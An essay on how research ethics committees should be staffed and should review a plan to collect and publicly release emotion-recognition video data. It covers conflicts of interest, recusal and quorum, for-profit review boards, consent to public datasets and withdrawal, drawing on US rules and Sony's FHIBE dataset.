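The ethics member raises questions that remain even when the paperwork is in order. An adult may lawfully consent to open release, but the committee still has to decide whether it is fair to seek that consent from someone who needs the fee. The Canadian policy calls for a mix of ethical theory, practice and experience, and notes that a board for social research may need a different kind of ethicist from a medical one. For datasets, a nurse or an administrator who has taken part in many reviews may be more useful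 than a philosopher who has never seen a consent form.

The committee needs someone from the field of application to judge whether the labels are meaningful. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the psychological evidence, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements do not reliably reveal what a person feels. A psychologist who knows this literature might ask the partners to call their labels "perceived emotion". She might also ask how many crowdworkers will see each clip and whether they will hear the sound. Egele and colleagues tell builders of emotion datasets to document both details.

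Committee members from the same backgrounds as the people recorded may catch errors that none of these specialists would. In a 2002 review of experiments, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people were somewhat better at recognising emotions expressed by members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. If all 50 crowdworkers come from one country and many of the volunteers from another, the labels may contain consistent mistakes.

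Google had English speakers in India label GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 comments from the largely American forum Reddit. In 2022 the labelling company Surge AI rechecked 1,000 of the comments and judged about 30 percent of the labels wrong. It attributed the errors partly to labellers missing American slang and references. Surge had a commercial interest in finding errors, but its explanation is plausible, and an American Reddit user on a review committee might well have asked who would label the comments.

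### Do committees have the expertise?

Many committees seem to lack technical knowledge. For *The Challenges of Big Data for Research Ethics Committees* (2022), Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues interviewed members of the seven regional committees that review health research in Switzerland. The members had little experience with projects that analyse very large datasets, lacked expertise in data science, and were unsure how to reduce the risks. Ferretti and colleagues recommend training, outside experts and shared review practices. University boards in Canada have also struggled to work out how the national policy applies to AI research.

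The Swiss evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what expertise committee members think they lack. It does not establish that a committee with a data scientist makes better decisions, and members may be wrong about which knowledge would help them. Still, when members admit that they do not know how to handle a type of project, it is reasonable to believe them.

An institution whose committee lacks expertise can appoint a specialist, invite one for each project or train its existing members. Inviting an adviser is cheapest if dataset plans are rare. But an adviser has no vote, and under the Canadian policy the board may disregard the advice. Under that policy, institutions should therefore change the membership if a board keeps needing the same kind of help. A university that reviews a face or voice dataset every month should probably give a specialist a permanent seat. Training would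 let ordinary members recognise when a plan needs an expert, though an afternoon's course will not teach them to attack a dataset themselves.

### The case for demographic diversity

Egele and colleagues ask for committee members from different demographic and cultural backgrounds. A committee of seven middle-aged white men would not meet this requirement, even if it included an excellent lawyer, an ethicist and a data scientist. Egele and colleagues do not explain what this diversity is supposed to achieve.

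The experiments on recognising emotions support one possible reason for diversity, that people with different backgrounds notice different problems, but only for certain plans. Background matters a good deal when the data are faces, accents or jokes, and much less when the question is whether a server is secure. It is also only a rough guide to experience. A woman who grew up in Lagos but has lived in Boston for 30 years may know less about how young Nigerians express annoyance than a white colleague who teaches in Lagos. A committee that needs particular knowledge should look for it directly.

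The US rule gives respect for the board's advice as the reason for diversity. People have more reason to accept a decision about themselves if people like them could serve on the board that made it. This is true even when members' backgrounds make no difference to what they notice in a plan. But a committee can also gain respect by looking diverse without giving its newer members any influence.

A common objection is that nobody can speak for a whole group. If one of the seven members is Black, other members may treat her opinion as that of all Black volunteers, though they will disagree about open release as much as anyone else. The volunteers did not elect her, and she has no way to consult them. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 people who chaired, administered or sat on US boards, and found that boards were often unsure whom their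 community members were supposed to represent.

Adding lay seats helps because two members from similar backgrounds can disagree in front of their colleagues, which makes it clear that neither speaks for the whole group. Australia requires two community members, and under Canadian policy, their number should increase with the size of the board. But a committee would need dozens of seats to reflect the variety among 200 volunteers. To hear from more people, the partners could show a sample consent form and three possible release plans to 20 people from the groups they intend to recruit, and ask which plans they would accept and why. The committee should have to answer the main objections in writing, because the consultation is worth little if the committee can silently ignore it.

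Former research participants also make good members. The Canadian policy calls it "highly desirable" to appoint them. Lexpert's *National standard aims to fortify framework for ethical review and oversight* reports that a new edition of a separate Canadian national standard for ethics boards also deals with participant representation. Someone who has sat in a studio while a researcher tried to make her cry can describe the experience without claiming to represent anyone else.

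Another objection is that lay members defer to the experts. Some of Klitzman's interviewees thought that community members had trouble following the science, but valued their help in making consent forms readable. Most of the interviewees were chairs and administrators, so the study mainly reflects their views. Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed board meetings at ten leading US medical centres for *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (2012), which is better evidence of how members behave in meetings. They found that community members took less part than other members in discussing research plans.

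Lay members who speak less can still have an effect, since one awkward question can change a consent form. Both studies also dealt largely with medical research, where a lay member may face 80 pages of pharmacology. A plan to film people and put the videos online is easier to understand. The lay member is at no disadvantage on some points, such as whether an ordinary person would expect "sharing with researchers" to include a surveillance company.

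A chair can also make lay members less likely to defer to the experts by asking them to speak first or having one of them present the consent form. The Canadian policy directs institutions to train community members, and Health Canada's own board cannot meet without one. According to the Government of Canada's *Research Ethics Board* page, its quorum of five must include members for ethics, law and the community, plus two with relevant expertise. A rule like this prevents a committee from appointing a lay member and then meeting when she can't attend.

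### Seven seats for the video project

Suppose the company and the university can appoint a new committee of seven to review their plan. None of the seven should be working on the project.

An experienced research ethicist, not necessarily a philosopher, should chair the committee. She should have reviewed studies that pay their volunteers, because the committee will have to decide whether the fee tempts people to accept a release they would otherwise refuse. She also has to make sure the specialists do not do all the talking.

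The second seat should go to a psychologist who studies facial expression. They can judge whether the recording methods are likely to distress anyone and whether viewers can apply the label "contemptuous" consistently. If the psychologist thinks the labels are worthless, the committee has little reason to accept any risk to the volunteers.

A machine-learning engineer who specialises in privacy takes the third seat. Before the meeting, she could try to identify a few consenting test volunteers from sample clips. The committee would learn more from her results than from a paragraph in the plan promising confidentiality.

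The fourth member should be a data-protection lawyer who works for neither the company nor the university. The lawyer would compare the consent form with the release licence and the contract between the two partners, since these documents may well contradict each other.

Two lay members should come from the communities where the partners plan to recruit, and at least one should have taken part in a recorded study before. They should differ in age and background, and neither should be a researcher or a lawyer. Their main task is to say what they would have understood from the consent form and how they would feel if a colleague found the video. With two lay members, the committee can still hear from one if the other is ill.

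The last seat should go to an experienced crowdworker. The 50 labellers probably don't count as human subjects, so an ordinary IRB might never discuss them. A crowdworker would know whether the pay per clip works out to a fair hourly wage after counting rejected work and unpaid time spent reading instructions. They would also know whether labellers will click "neutral" to get through a tedious batch, which could ruin the dataset.

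This committee would exceed the US minimum and cover the roles that the Canadian policy requires. Its seven members would meet China's minimum but fall one short of Australia's, and none is a professional carer or pastoral member. The lack of such a member matters if the team asks volunteers to recall a bereavement. The committee should then invite a grief counsellor to comment on the recording session, or give her an eighth seat if the partners plan more studies of this kind.

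It also has no seat for the drivers whom a carmaker might monitor with a system trained on the videos. The partners do not yet know whether the buyers will be carmakers, schools or employers, and a committee with a member for each would be too large to hold a useful discussion. The chair could instead invite a drivers' association, a teachers' union and a group that represents job applicants to comment on the release plan before the vote.

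## Conflicts of interest and the outside member

The people best able to judge a dataset plan often have a reason to want it approved. A psychologist who studies facial expression can tell the partners in the video project whether their emotion labels make sense, but she may also hope to use the videos. Ethics committees usually respond by barring members with a conflict of interest from the decision and by giving at least one seat to someone from outside the organisation.

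### Conflicts in dataset work

A committee member who expects to be an author of the paper introducing the dataset has a conflict of interest, because she loses a publication and perhaps many citations if the committee refuses the release. In a letter about trials of treatments for childhood cancer, OHRP (2005) accepted that expected authorship, academic advancement and professional reputation can each create a conflict, as financial interests can.

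Another member may plan to train a model on the data, which gives her a stake in both the approval and the terms of release. If the committee limits the videos to approved researchers, she has to apply for them, and if it requires blurred faces, the videos may be useless to her.

Financial conflicts are easier to recognise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a typical medical example in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023): a member reviews a drug company's study while she or a relative works for the company or advises it for pay. In the video project, a member might own shares in the company, or her husband might work on the product that will use the emotion labels.

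GAO also counts a close personal or professional relationship with the investigator as a conflict of interest. A professor whose doctoral student submits the plan wants the student to finish on time. A junior lecturer may be just as compromised if the applicant is her head of department and will decide her promotion. Some conflicts give a member a reason to oppose a project. A member who is building a competing emotion dataset would gain if the committee held up the partners for six months.

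The institution can have a stake too, since a university may want the company's money, the publicity or the next joint project. Excluding individual members does little about this because nearly all of them work for the university. GAO found that neither the Common Rule nor the Food and Drug Administration's regulations require boards to manage such "organizational conflicts", but 10 of the 11 boards it examined had procedures for them. Four of the five boards attached to a research institution barred anyone responsible for bringing in research funding, such as a vice president for research. Institutions may also send a study to an outside board if they have financial ties to its sponsor. GAO chose the 11 boards for variety, so its counts don't show how common these precautions are nationally.

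### Recusal and the power of officials

Under section 46.107(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the initial or continuing review of a project, "except to provide information requested by the IRB". This withdrawal from discussion and vote is called recusal. A psychologist who will co-write the dataset paper may therefore tell the board how long the recording sessions last if it asks her, but she may not stay to argue that the risk is small. The rule is hard to enforce because an expert can answer a factual question in a way that favours her project. A careful chair would also put the important questions to a second expert.

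Under Section 46.112, the institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. A university president who feared bad publicity could stop the video project after the board had approved it. If the board refused the open release, however, the president could not overrule it to please the company.

This protection is real but narrow. Officials usually appoint the members and pay the staff, so a president who dislikes the committee's refusals can look for more agreeable members the next year. The section also covers only research under the Common Rule, so a company that pays for its own dataset can give its executives the final decision.

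### How recusals can stop a board

A meeting needs a majority of the members, including a nonscientist, so the quorum for a board of five is three. Under HHS guidance on meeting minutes, issued in 2017 and still current, members who recuse themselves do not count towards the quorum. They still count as members of the board, so the quorum remains three however many recuse themselves.

| Members recused | Members left | Can the board act? | Votes needed to approve if all who are left attend |
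|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Yes | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes, but only if all three attend | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | No | None possible |

The table applies only if a nonscientist is among the members left. If the board has only one nonscientist and she recuses herself, it cannot act on that plan even though four members remain. UC San Diego's guidance applies the same rules to a five-member board. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, warns that a board may lose its quorum if members recuse themselves or the nonscientist has to leave the room.

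Unlike a recused member, a member who abstains is still present, so she counts towards the quorum and makes a majority harder to reach. If three members are present and one abstains, both of the others must vote in favour. In its guidance, HHS therefore tells boards not to record a recusal as an abstention, and recommends that the minutes name the recused member and give the reason.

Suppose a university board of five receives the video plan. One member will be an author of the dataset paper, another supervises the applicant and a third owns shares in the company. All three must recuse themselves, which leaves too few members to decide. The review would also stop if none of the scientists had a conflict but the only nonscientist, a retired schoolteacher, had to recuse herself because her son works at the company.

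The usual remedy is an alternate, a substitute whom the institution appoints in advance. According to training slides from OHRP, an alternate should have a background and expertise comparable to the absent member's and fill the same role, whether scientist, nonscientist or outside member. The schoolteacher's alternate could therefore be another lay person but not an engineer. A larger board also helps. The seven-member committee proposed for the video project has a quorum of four, so it could lose three members to recusal if everyone else attended.

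### Can a small field find members without conflicts?

Egele and colleagues advise having no conflicted members at all, which sounds stricter than the US rule of recusal. Much of the difference comes from the kind of committee. A university board reviews hundreds of unrelated plans and would soon run out of members if a stake in any one of them disqualified a person altogether. Egele and colleagues have in mind a committee that a team creates for its own dataset. Recusing a conflicted member from that committee's only project would leave her with nothing to do, so the team might as well choose someone else.

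Whether the team can find someone else depends on how widely it defines a conflict. Almost any researcher in emotion recognition might download the videos one day. If the team counts that possibility as a conflict, it has to exclude nearly everyone who understands the subject.

OHRP faced a similar problem in 2005. The National Cancer Institute ran a central board for trials of childhood cancer treatments, and some of its members were also investigators in the Children's Oncology Group, the network that ran the trials. OHRP first held that a member had a conflict if she could reasonably expect to enrol patients in the trial later. She could still advise the board as a consultant, but could not vote. The institute and the board's members asked OHRP to reconsider.

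OHRP then narrowed its definition of a conflict. Members still had a conflict if they had designed the trial, would analyse or publish its results, or led it at their own hospital. They also had one if they had enrolled a patient or merely identified a particular child as a candidate, because OHRP reasoned that they then became advocates for the trial. A general expectation of enrolling patients in future no longer disqualified a member.

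The same distinction would work reasonably well for datasets. A researcher who might use the emotion videos if they turn out to be good could sit on the committee, but not one who has promised results from them in a grant application or has a student waiting for them. Under that definition, most teams should be able to follow the advice of Egele and colleagues, if necessary by inviting someone from a neighbouring field, such as the study of emotion in speech. But in the cancer case, the regulator also relaxed its definition after the experts objected, and a committee that did this whenever it ran short of members would soon have no effective rule. If the only person with the necessary knowledge has a conflict, the committee should hear her as an adviser and decide without her.

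### Do members declare their conflicts?

Recusal works only if members admit their conflicts. For a study published in 2006, Eric Campbell and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 893 review board members at 100 US academic institutions. Times Higher Education reported that more than a third of those who replied had ties to industry. A tie becomes a conflict only when the board reviews a relevant study, and 15 percent said their board had considered at least one proposal from a company with which they had ties, or from one of its competitors.

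Campbell's group repeated the survey in 2014 and compared the results in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (2015). It found that 32 percent of members had industry ties, compared with 37 percent in 2005, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the medical news site MDedge reports that among members with a conflict, the share who disclosed it to the board rose from 55 to 80 percent, and the share who always left the room rose from 38 to 68 percent.

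A quarter of them had nevertheless voted on a study in which they had a conflict. According to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical papers, that share had not changed significantly since 2005. Almost a third of respondents did not know whether their board had a policy on conflicts. These are members' own accounts, so the true figures are probably worse. The respondents also come from medical schools and teaching hospitals, where most ties are to drug and device companies. Machine-learning academics often consult for technology companies or hold joint posts with them, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more scrupulous.

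Nine of the 11 boards that GAO examined required members to disclose conflicts of interest on appointment, but only six had a process for updating the disclosures. Ten reminded members at the start of each meeting to recuse themselves if they had a conflict. One checked its doctors against Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay them. There is no such register for technology companies, so a dataset committee has to rely on asking its members. It should ask specific questions, such as whether a member expects to be an author or has already planned work that needs the data, because someone who thinks of a conflict as a bribe may honestly answer no to a general question.

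### What the outside member adds

An outside member does not depend on the institution for her salary or promotion, which gives some protection against the institution's interest in approval. The ban on immediate relatives of anyone at the institution serves the same purpose, but past contact with the institution is allowed. OHRP's slides treat patients, research participants and former students as outsiders if they have no other association with the institution, and paying a member for her service does not change her status.

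An outside member can still have a conflict of interest. The schoolteacher with a son at the company has no connection with the university, but she has a stake in the video project. The definition also admits people who are outsiders mainly in a formal sense. One woman Klitzman interviewed had been a board's administrator and then its chair. She stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a small research company whose studies the same board reviewed. At another institution, one community member was a retired director of research. People like these understand the plans they read, but they are unlikely to see them as a research volunteer would.

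Outside members often find the role uncomfortable. Klitzman cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 outside and nonscientist members from 11 boards. They had served for more than eight years on average, and 72 percent had advanced degrees. Even so, 88 percent had at times felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists, and 78 percent wanted more education for the job. This may depend on the institution. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that 28 nonscientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health said they contributed actively and their colleagues listened to them.

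Observations of meetings give a more mixed picture than these complaints. Boards usually assign each plan to one or more members, who read it closely and present it to the others. In the 17 meetings that Lidz and colleagues recorded, community members' participation was limited mainly when they were assigned reviewers. They were seldom the main reviewer and were less active than others as the second or third. They played a markedly greater role in discussing plans that the board had not assigned to them. As assigned reviewers, they were more likely than their colleagues to raise confidentiality, and in general discussion they focused more on what the consent form told people. Confidentiality and consent are two of the most important subjects for a dataset of faces.

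How much outside members change decisions is less clear. The chair of one board told Klitzman that the board gave extra weight to its community members and would postpone a plan if the consent form was unclear. Other boards used community members only to check the form's wording. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world, several of which describe scientists and doctors dominating the discussion. The review found little evidence about what membership makes a board most effective.

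One of the 38 studies suggests a way to make better use of outsiders. It compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a particular community. The nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisers saw themselves as experts on their own community. A dataset committee could tell its outside member what relevant experience she brings, such as having been a paid volunteer in a recording study, instead of just calling her the "lay member".

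More outside members would probably also help. The National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* records that two national bodies recommended that public members make up at least a quarter of a board. A US board of five with one outside member falls short of that, and that member does not have to attend meetings. Some boards in GAO's sample chose to require an outside member at every meeting.

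### Boards for hire

An institution can avoid reviewing its own research by sending it to an independent board, which does not belong to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Some independent boards are non-profit, but the largest are businesses that charge for reviews.

Independent review boards have grown quickly. The US Government Accountability Office counted about 2,300 active US boards in 2021. Only 2 percent were independent, but they reviewed 48 percent of the drug research in federal data that year, up from 25 percent in 2012. The most recent figures may exaggerate the trend because the pandemic interrupted research at universities and hospitals. Two companies with private-equity owners, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 percent of the independent boards' share. Both grew by buying or merging with smaller competitors.

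Independent boards can have a financial conflict of interest, because a company that dislikes one board's decisions can take its next study to another, and a board that often refuses studies may lose customers. The firm that owns the board may also sell the same client other services, such as study design advice, and the firm's investors may own shares in companies whose research the board reviews. The independent boards in GAO's sample had rules against the more obvious abuses. These rules barred members from holding equity in the firm, kept sales staff out of meetings and prevented investors from seeing the plans under review.

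Defenders of independent boards point first to speed. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to establish an average, but most of the experts GAO interviewed also considered independent boards efficient. Better resources are a plausible explanation, so speed does not necessarily indicate carelessness. University boards rely largely on unpaid staff with other jobs, whereas independent boards can pay their members, meet at least weekly, and hire specialists to prepare the reviews.

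Members of independent boards also have fewer ties to the investigator. They don't have offices near hers, hope for her vote on a promotion, or work for the university that wants her grant. In the video project, a commercial board would have no reason to protect the university's partnership with the company, but it might hope to review the company's future datasets.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed feared that a focus on profit or speed might draw attention away from harm to participants. GAO reported these fears as the interviewees' opinions, and some of the same interviewees praised the training and resources that private investment had paid for. GAO did not compare the decisions of for-profit boards with those of university boards, so its report does not show which kind protects people better. Senator Warren's office (2023) nonetheless presented the report as showing that private-equity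 ownership had made conflicts of interest worse.

### The undercover test

GAO had tested independent boards more directly in 2008 and 2009, as Kutz described in his testimony to Congress, *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a risky device for healing women after surgery, then sent the study plan to three real boards.

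One board unanimously approved the plan after asking for small changes, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It had accepted a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, which a search of the agency's public database would have exposed. The other two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up, and a member of one later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

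Coast IRB was the board that approved the plan. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that the operation was illegal and harmful, according to a company press release in Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009). BioWorld reported that he also argued that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials and that Coast had no reason to suspect fraud. This does not answer the main criticism, which is that Coast should have seen from the plan itself that nobody had shown the device to be safe. The other two boards saw this, although they did not question the forged documents either. Coast agreed to take on no new studies under Food and Drug Administration rules, and it later closed.

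The result shows that a company looking for an easy board could find one, and that two other independent boards could do the job properly. It does not show that a third of independent boards are careless, because the investigators had picked boards whose initial paperwork looked light. It also does not show that university boards would have done better, because the investigators tested none.

GAO also set up a fake board that consisted of a website, invented officials and a mailbox. It advertised "Fast Approval!" and called itself "HHS approved" because it had registered. A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a study that involved invasive surgery. Because the study was privately funded and tested no product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, the board could have approved the new site even if it had never registered with a federal agency. An unregistered board could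 likewise approve a privately funded video dataset.

Inspection has since improved for drug research. According to GAO's record of what agencies did after the 2023 report, the Food and Drug Administration found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. That is more than their share of all boards but far less than their share of the work, and the agency now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. These inspections cover research on drugs and other products the agency regulates, so they give a dataset team little assurance about how the same board would review a collection of face images. A team hiring an independent board should ask whether its members hold shares in the firm, whether sales staff can learn how they voted, and how often the board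 has refused a plan or required major changes.

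## How a committee reviews a dataset plan and decides

Under the Common Rule, university and commercial boards follow the same procedure. The team applies, staff choose the type of review, reviewers check the plan against seven criteria, and the board decides. Suppose that a federal grant supports the video project and that the proposed seven-member committee serves as the university's board.

### The application

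The partners submit a description of the study, the advertisement for volunteers and the consent form. For a dataset, the board should also ask for the release licence, the contract between the partners and the instructions to labellers, because these determine what happens to the recordings after collection.

*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues at Sony AI, 2023) recommends writing a purpose statement before collecting any images of people. The statement explains why the team wants the data, what the dataset should contain, and who may use it for what. A team that documents its dataset only afterwards can adjust the stated purpose to fit whatever it collected. The purpose also needs to be specific. A committee can judge a plan to test whether software labels older and younger faces equally well, but it can't tell which recordings a team needs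 to "advance emotion recognition".

Andrews and colleagues also provide a checklist that avoids yes-or-no questions. One item concerns how people with little technical skill or poor internet access will withdraw their consent. The partners would have to describe a procedure for this, rather than tick a box for "participants may withdraw" as they could on an ordinary form.

### Exempt, expedited or full-board review

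Staff check the application for missing documents and then choose the route: exemption, expedited review by the chair or an experienced member, or a full meeting. The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) sets out this choice as a series of questions. The Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center wrote it with WCG, one of the two large commercial review companies, for studies in which an AI system affects patients. Much of it concerns problems such as software that changes during a trial, but its questions about data suit datasets well.

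If a project involves human subjects and no exemption applies, the type of review depends mainly on whether the risk is "minimal", meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The full committee must meet to review a project with more than minimal risk.

A minimal-risk project can get expedited review if it fits a category on a federal list, OHRP's *Expedited Review Categories (1998)*. The list includes voice, video and image recordings made for research, and Teachers College, Columbia University's *Get to Know a Review Category* gives recorded interviews and focus groups as examples. A guide from East Carolina University (2019) reproduces two other categories that matter for datasets: records collected for a non-research purpose, such as medical treatment, and research on individual or group behaviour.

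The recordings category covers both a tape in a locked cabinet and a file that anyone can download, so the reviewer has to distinguish between them. If she finds that a listed project poses more than minimal risk, she sends it to a full meeting, and the board must keep a record of her reasons under the rule in the eCFR.

Much therefore depends on the comparison with daily life. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, meant to test image software for bias. WCG's board approved the project before collection began in April 2023 (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Sony's lawyers, outside lawyers and Sony's AI Ethics Office also examined the plan (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Hutiri and Hoag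 describe the collection as minimal risk because taking a photograph is unlikely to cause physical or financial harm beyond that of ordinary life. They compare the dangers of release, including deepfakes, with those of posting pictures on social media.

That comparison is fair only up to a point, because people who post their own pictures can often choose the audience and delete the post later, and they seldom attach their ancestry, skin tone and exact age. The video project also seems riskier than FHIBE, since few people would post a film of themselves crying for strangers to analyse. The reviewer sends the project to a full meeting.

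### The seven criteria

The board must find that the plan satisfies all seven requirements in Section 46.111(a), so excellent security can't make up for a misleading consent form. The table shows how these requirements apply to the partners' first draft.

| Criterion | What the board asks about a dataset | The video plan as submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimised risk | Does the team collect or release anything it doesn't need? | Volunteers recall a bereavement, though a sad film might do |
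| Risk against benefit | Is the knowledge worth the remaining risk? | No explanation of what open download adds |
| Fair selection | Why these people, and can they afford to refuse? | Recruitment mainly at a job centre |
| Consent | Would a reasonable person understand who may use the data? | The form mentions only "sharing with researchers" |
| Documentation of consent | Can the team show what each person agreed to? | One signature covers both filming and release |
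| Monitoring | Who will notice if someone comes to harm? | Nobody, once filming ends |
| Privacy | Who can see the data and identify people? | Names deleted, faces and voices untouched |

Teams often object that privacy measures spoil the data. A board can reasonably ask them to test this before it accepts the objection. Sony ran such a test on its own photographs. Software painted over bystanders, licence plates and similar background details in about 10 percent of the images. Xiang and colleagues compared how image software performed on four tasks before and after this change and found no significant difference.

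Painting over the whole person also protects bystanders better than blurring the face. Andrews and colleagues cite work in which software used the rest of the body to re-identify people with hidden faces more often than chance. Neither method works for the volunteers in the video project, because their expressions are the data.

When the board weighs risk against benefit, it counts any benefit to the volunteers and the importance of the knowledge gained, but it must leave out the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. Boards do not normally treat payment as a benefit, since a team could then justify any risk by raising the fee. The partners must therefore justify the videos by what researchers will learn from them. They should expect hard questions, because Andrews and colleagues list emotion prediction among the harmful uses of image data, and Sony's terms forbid anyone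 to evaluate emotion-recognition tools on FHIBE. The board need not share that view, but it should ask the partners to respond to it.

Selecting participants fairly is difficult when a team wants a varied dataset. Andrews and colleagues describe an attempt to reduce racial bias in face data by recruiting homeless people of colour, which placed the burden on people who would have found it hard to refuse. They advise teams to treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, depending on a person's circumstances. By that standard, an unemployed volunteer who needs the fee may be vulnerable even though she is a competent adult.

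Low pay exploits people, and high pay may tempt them to ignore risks. Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that. A board might ask whether such high pay made refusal harder in poorer countries. Suppliers also offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, which Xiang and colleagues think may have encouraged people to submit photographs of others. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images of 1,718 apparent subjects. It then searched the web for 400 randomly chosen people from those who remained and found pictures of 14. The video partners can avoid most of this problem because they meet their volunteers and can check their identity.

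The monitoring criterion applies only "when appropriate". It makes most sense for drug trials, where doctors watch the incoming data for signs of harm. For the videos, it means having someone in the studio who can stop a session, and someone who handles reports of misuse after release.

On privacy, the MRCT Center suggests asking whether data are "linkable" to a person, as well as whether they count as identifiable under the rule. Under its framework, audio and video recordings are direct identifiers, like names and email addresses. By that standard, the partners have removed one identifier from their files and left two. The Center also suggests asking how likely it is that someone "with access and intent" could connect the data to an individual. The machine-learning member can test this by trying to make the connection.

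### Consent to a public dataset

The rule requires a consent form to begin with the information most likely to help someone decide. In a drug trial that might be the side effects. For the videos it is their release, which should come before details such as the session length and studio location. Volunteers must receive whatever a reasonable person would want to know, in language they understand, with a chance to discuss it. The form may not ask them to give up legal rights or excuse the partners from liability for negligence.

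One compulsory statement in the form does not suit public datasets well. The team must tell people either that it might remove identifiers from their information and then share it for future research without asking again, or that it will not share the information even with identifiers removed. Neither option covers the partners' plan to share faces with the identifiers still in them, so the team has to explain that plan separately in the form, under the purpose of the study, its foreseeable risks and the limits of confidentiality.

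The elements of broad consent make a better template. A team that uses broad consent must describe the kinds of research that may follow, the kinds of institutions that may carry it out, whether the data may be shared, and how long it may be stored and used, even if the answer is "indefinitely". Unless the team will give people details of each study, it must also tell them that they won't get those details and that they might have refused some of the studies. The video form could include the last point almost unchanged: "Companies and universities we have never heard of may use your recording. You might object to some of what they do, and we will not ask you first."

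Sony required its suppliers to give people much of this information before they signed up, including the pay range, the fact that their images and demographic details would be public, and the risk that someone might use the pictures for deepfakes or "catfishing" (posing as another person online). Applicants also had to answer correctly two of three English questions, such as which word means the same as "significant". A person could pass this vocabulary test without understanding what public release involves. The video partners could ask each volunteer to say in her own words who will be able to see the film.

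Sony also told suppliers not to help people sign up, beyond technical support, so that no one would feel rushed or pressured. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves people fewer chances to ask questions. Anyone with doubts about the form had to write to a contact address. A researcher in a studio can answer questions immediately, but she also wants the volunteer to agree. Someone with no stake in the recruitment numbers would be better placed to explain the form.

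Consent normally requires a signature, which may be electronic, and the volunteer must get a copy of the form. A board may waive the signature for minimal-risk research that involves no procedure for which people normally sign a consent form outside research. It may also waive it if the form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality. The second exception fits an anonymous survey about drug use but not a video of someone's face.

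Sony excluded 5,855 of the 28,703 images it collected, about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. A team that plans to release 200 videos should therefore check the forms before the volunteers leave the studio.

### Withdrawal after download

The Common Rule lets people stop taking part at any time without penalty, but it does not expressly entitle them to have existing recordings deleted. If the partners delete their own copy after release, the copies that users have downloaded remain, as do any models trained on the video.

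Under the MRCT Center's framework, which reflects practice in clinical trials, boards check that participants understand their data cannot be removed from the study database once it is collected. A public dataset should give people more control over their data. People in Sony's FHIBE dataset can withdraw some or all of their data for as long as the dataset is available, and they keep their payment. Sony aims to handle each request within 30 days. It confirms the person's identity, publishes a new version without the images, and emails every registered user telling them to delete the old one. Where possible, it replaces each removed image with one of a similar person.

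The system works only because users register, so Sony knows whom to email, and it still relies on them to comply. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that withdrawal does not affect software or publications already derived from the data, a limit participants agreed to in advance. Withdrawing from FHIBE is still worthwhile because a participant can expect her picture to be left out of future downloads, but copies may remain on the computers of people who already downloaded it.

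Andrews and colleagues also suggest giving participants a continuing say in how their data is used. With "dynamic consent", participants use an online service to accept or refuse particular uses as they arise. A steering board of participants could instead decide for everyone. For 200 volunteers, a small board seems more practical than asking everyone about every request, but volunteers who disagree with its decisions would need a way to leave. At a minimum, Andrews and colleagues want a simple way to withdraw that does not depend entirely on the internet.

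The FHIBE images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per released image, not counting the work of 25 Sony researchers, engineers and managers. GeoDE, a crowdsourced collection of photographs of objects, cost $1.08 per image. Consent is only one reason for the gap, since FHIBE also has unusually detailed labels. Still, a team that promises to let people withdraw for 20 years should show the board who will pay for this for the whole period.

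### When a board may waive consent

A board may approve research without consent only if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The team could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If the team wants identifiable data, it could not practicably use data without identifiers.
- The waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, people will receive further information afterwards.

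Suppose a university wants 100,000 old chest X-rays with the patients' names. Finding every patient may be impracticable, but software can learn to recognise pneumonia without the names, so the request fails the third condition. The video partners fail the second condition because they meet every volunteer and can ask for consent.

The board also can't waive consent for a later use of someone's identifiable data if that person has already refused broad consent to it. A team therefore has to keep track of who refused, and may be tempted not to ask for broad consent in the first place.

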